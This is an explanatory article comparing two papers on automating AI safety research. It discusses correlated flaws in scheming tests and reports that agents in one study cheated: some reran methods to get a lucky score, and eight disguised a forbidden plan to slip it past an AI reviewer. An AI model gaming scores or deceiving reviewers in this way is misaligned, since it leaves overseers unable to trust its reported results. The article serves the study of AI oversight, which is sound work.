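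Some of this research consists of crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, where experts can agree on whether the result is right. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, though many are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. On *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, people's judgement is also systematically wrong. One example is deciding how much an honesty test on a small, safe model reveals about a far more capable one. Researchers can't prove the answer, and they can't safely test it by putting the capable model where it could do serious harm.

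Training on reviewers' approval makes mistakes in such work harder to find, because the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers miss, as in the earlier example of 1,000 answers. AI agents also write much faster than people, so reviewers have less time for each result.

Some errors will be unlike any a human colleague would make. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. This is easy to fix once somebody notices, but a reviewer used to checking people's work may not think to look at the file name.

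Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how researchers combine evidence. Suppose a safe model passes a given test 90% of the time, a scheming model passes it 45% of the time, and both kinds of model are equally likely at the start. If a model passes ten independent tests of this kind, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets a scheming model pass as easily as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 17%, and passing a hundred more tests with the same possible flaw would hardly lower it. Researchers who assumed the tests were independent could report all ten results accurately and still be far too confident that the model is safe. AI agents may share such flaws more often than people do, because copies of one model have the same training.

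In most sciences, researchers eventually discover errors like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to give it up. Being wrong for decades did little harm. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, people may discover the error only when they are already using a dangerous model.

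Bowkis and colleagues describe two possible approaches but think neither is ready. Developers could train agents on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of finished honesty tests, and hope the skill carries over to designing better tests. But this training can't be more reliable than the tests it uses. Developers could also break an assessment into smaller questions, as debate does, but existing methods offer no good way to combine correlated probabilities.

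The paper makes an argument but doesn't measure how often any of this happens. It acknowledges that human safety research has many of the same weaknesses, so the open question is how much worse AI agents would make them. The point about trial and error seems the strongest, though it applies less to failures that already appear in today's models, which developers can find and fix without much harm.

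In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner argue for automating research on alignment failures. Public tests exist for many of these failures, so a fix can be judged by its score, with less reliance on reviewers' flawed judgement. People's time is also the bottleneck in this work, since somebody has to propose each method, run it and check for side effects.

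In this study, Claude reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing methods, training a small model for about half an hour each time, and receiving a score. They saw none of the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test secret. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten problems, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while Claude's winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and luck probably contributed to its result.

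An AI monitor flagged cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it had tried to get a forbidden plan past an AI reviewer by disguising it. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed other cheating.

The scores are also less objective than they seem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda found that models sometimes treat the prompts in MASK, one of the tests for deception, as fiction. A separate check was supposed to reject any method that damaged the model's other abilities, but the ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed because the check used too few questions to show that the drops were not due to chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out only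 a collapse in the model's abilities.

The researchers then tried a task closer to what developers will need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% in an audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but an AI model scored the audits, and they covered only problems people had thought to list.

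Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to the hard-to-supervise work that Bowkis and colleagues describe, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Agents can improve scores on known problems, but someone still has to judge whether good scores on ten tests mean a model is safe.

| Claim | Check available | Delay | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
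| A short counterexample disproves a conjecture | Working it out by hand | Minutes | Very little |
| A theorem has a formal proof | Lean, plus a person who reads the statement | Minutes to days, longer if the definitions are long | A statement that doesn't say what was meant |
| A program works | Automatic tests | Seconds to hours | Inputs that nobody tested |
| An essay or report is good | A checklist and an AI judge | Seconds | Falsehoods that meet every item |
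| A protein binds to its target | A laboratory test | Weeks or months | Whether it is safe or useful |
| A product will suit the customer | Feedback after the purchase | Days, or none if simulated | Bad advice not to buy, and errors in the simulation |
| A new method makes a model less deceptive | Several tests, one of them secret | Hours | Kinds of deception that no test covers |
| The next model is safe to deploy | Judgement based on many indirect tests | Possibly until it does harm | Flaws that the tests share |
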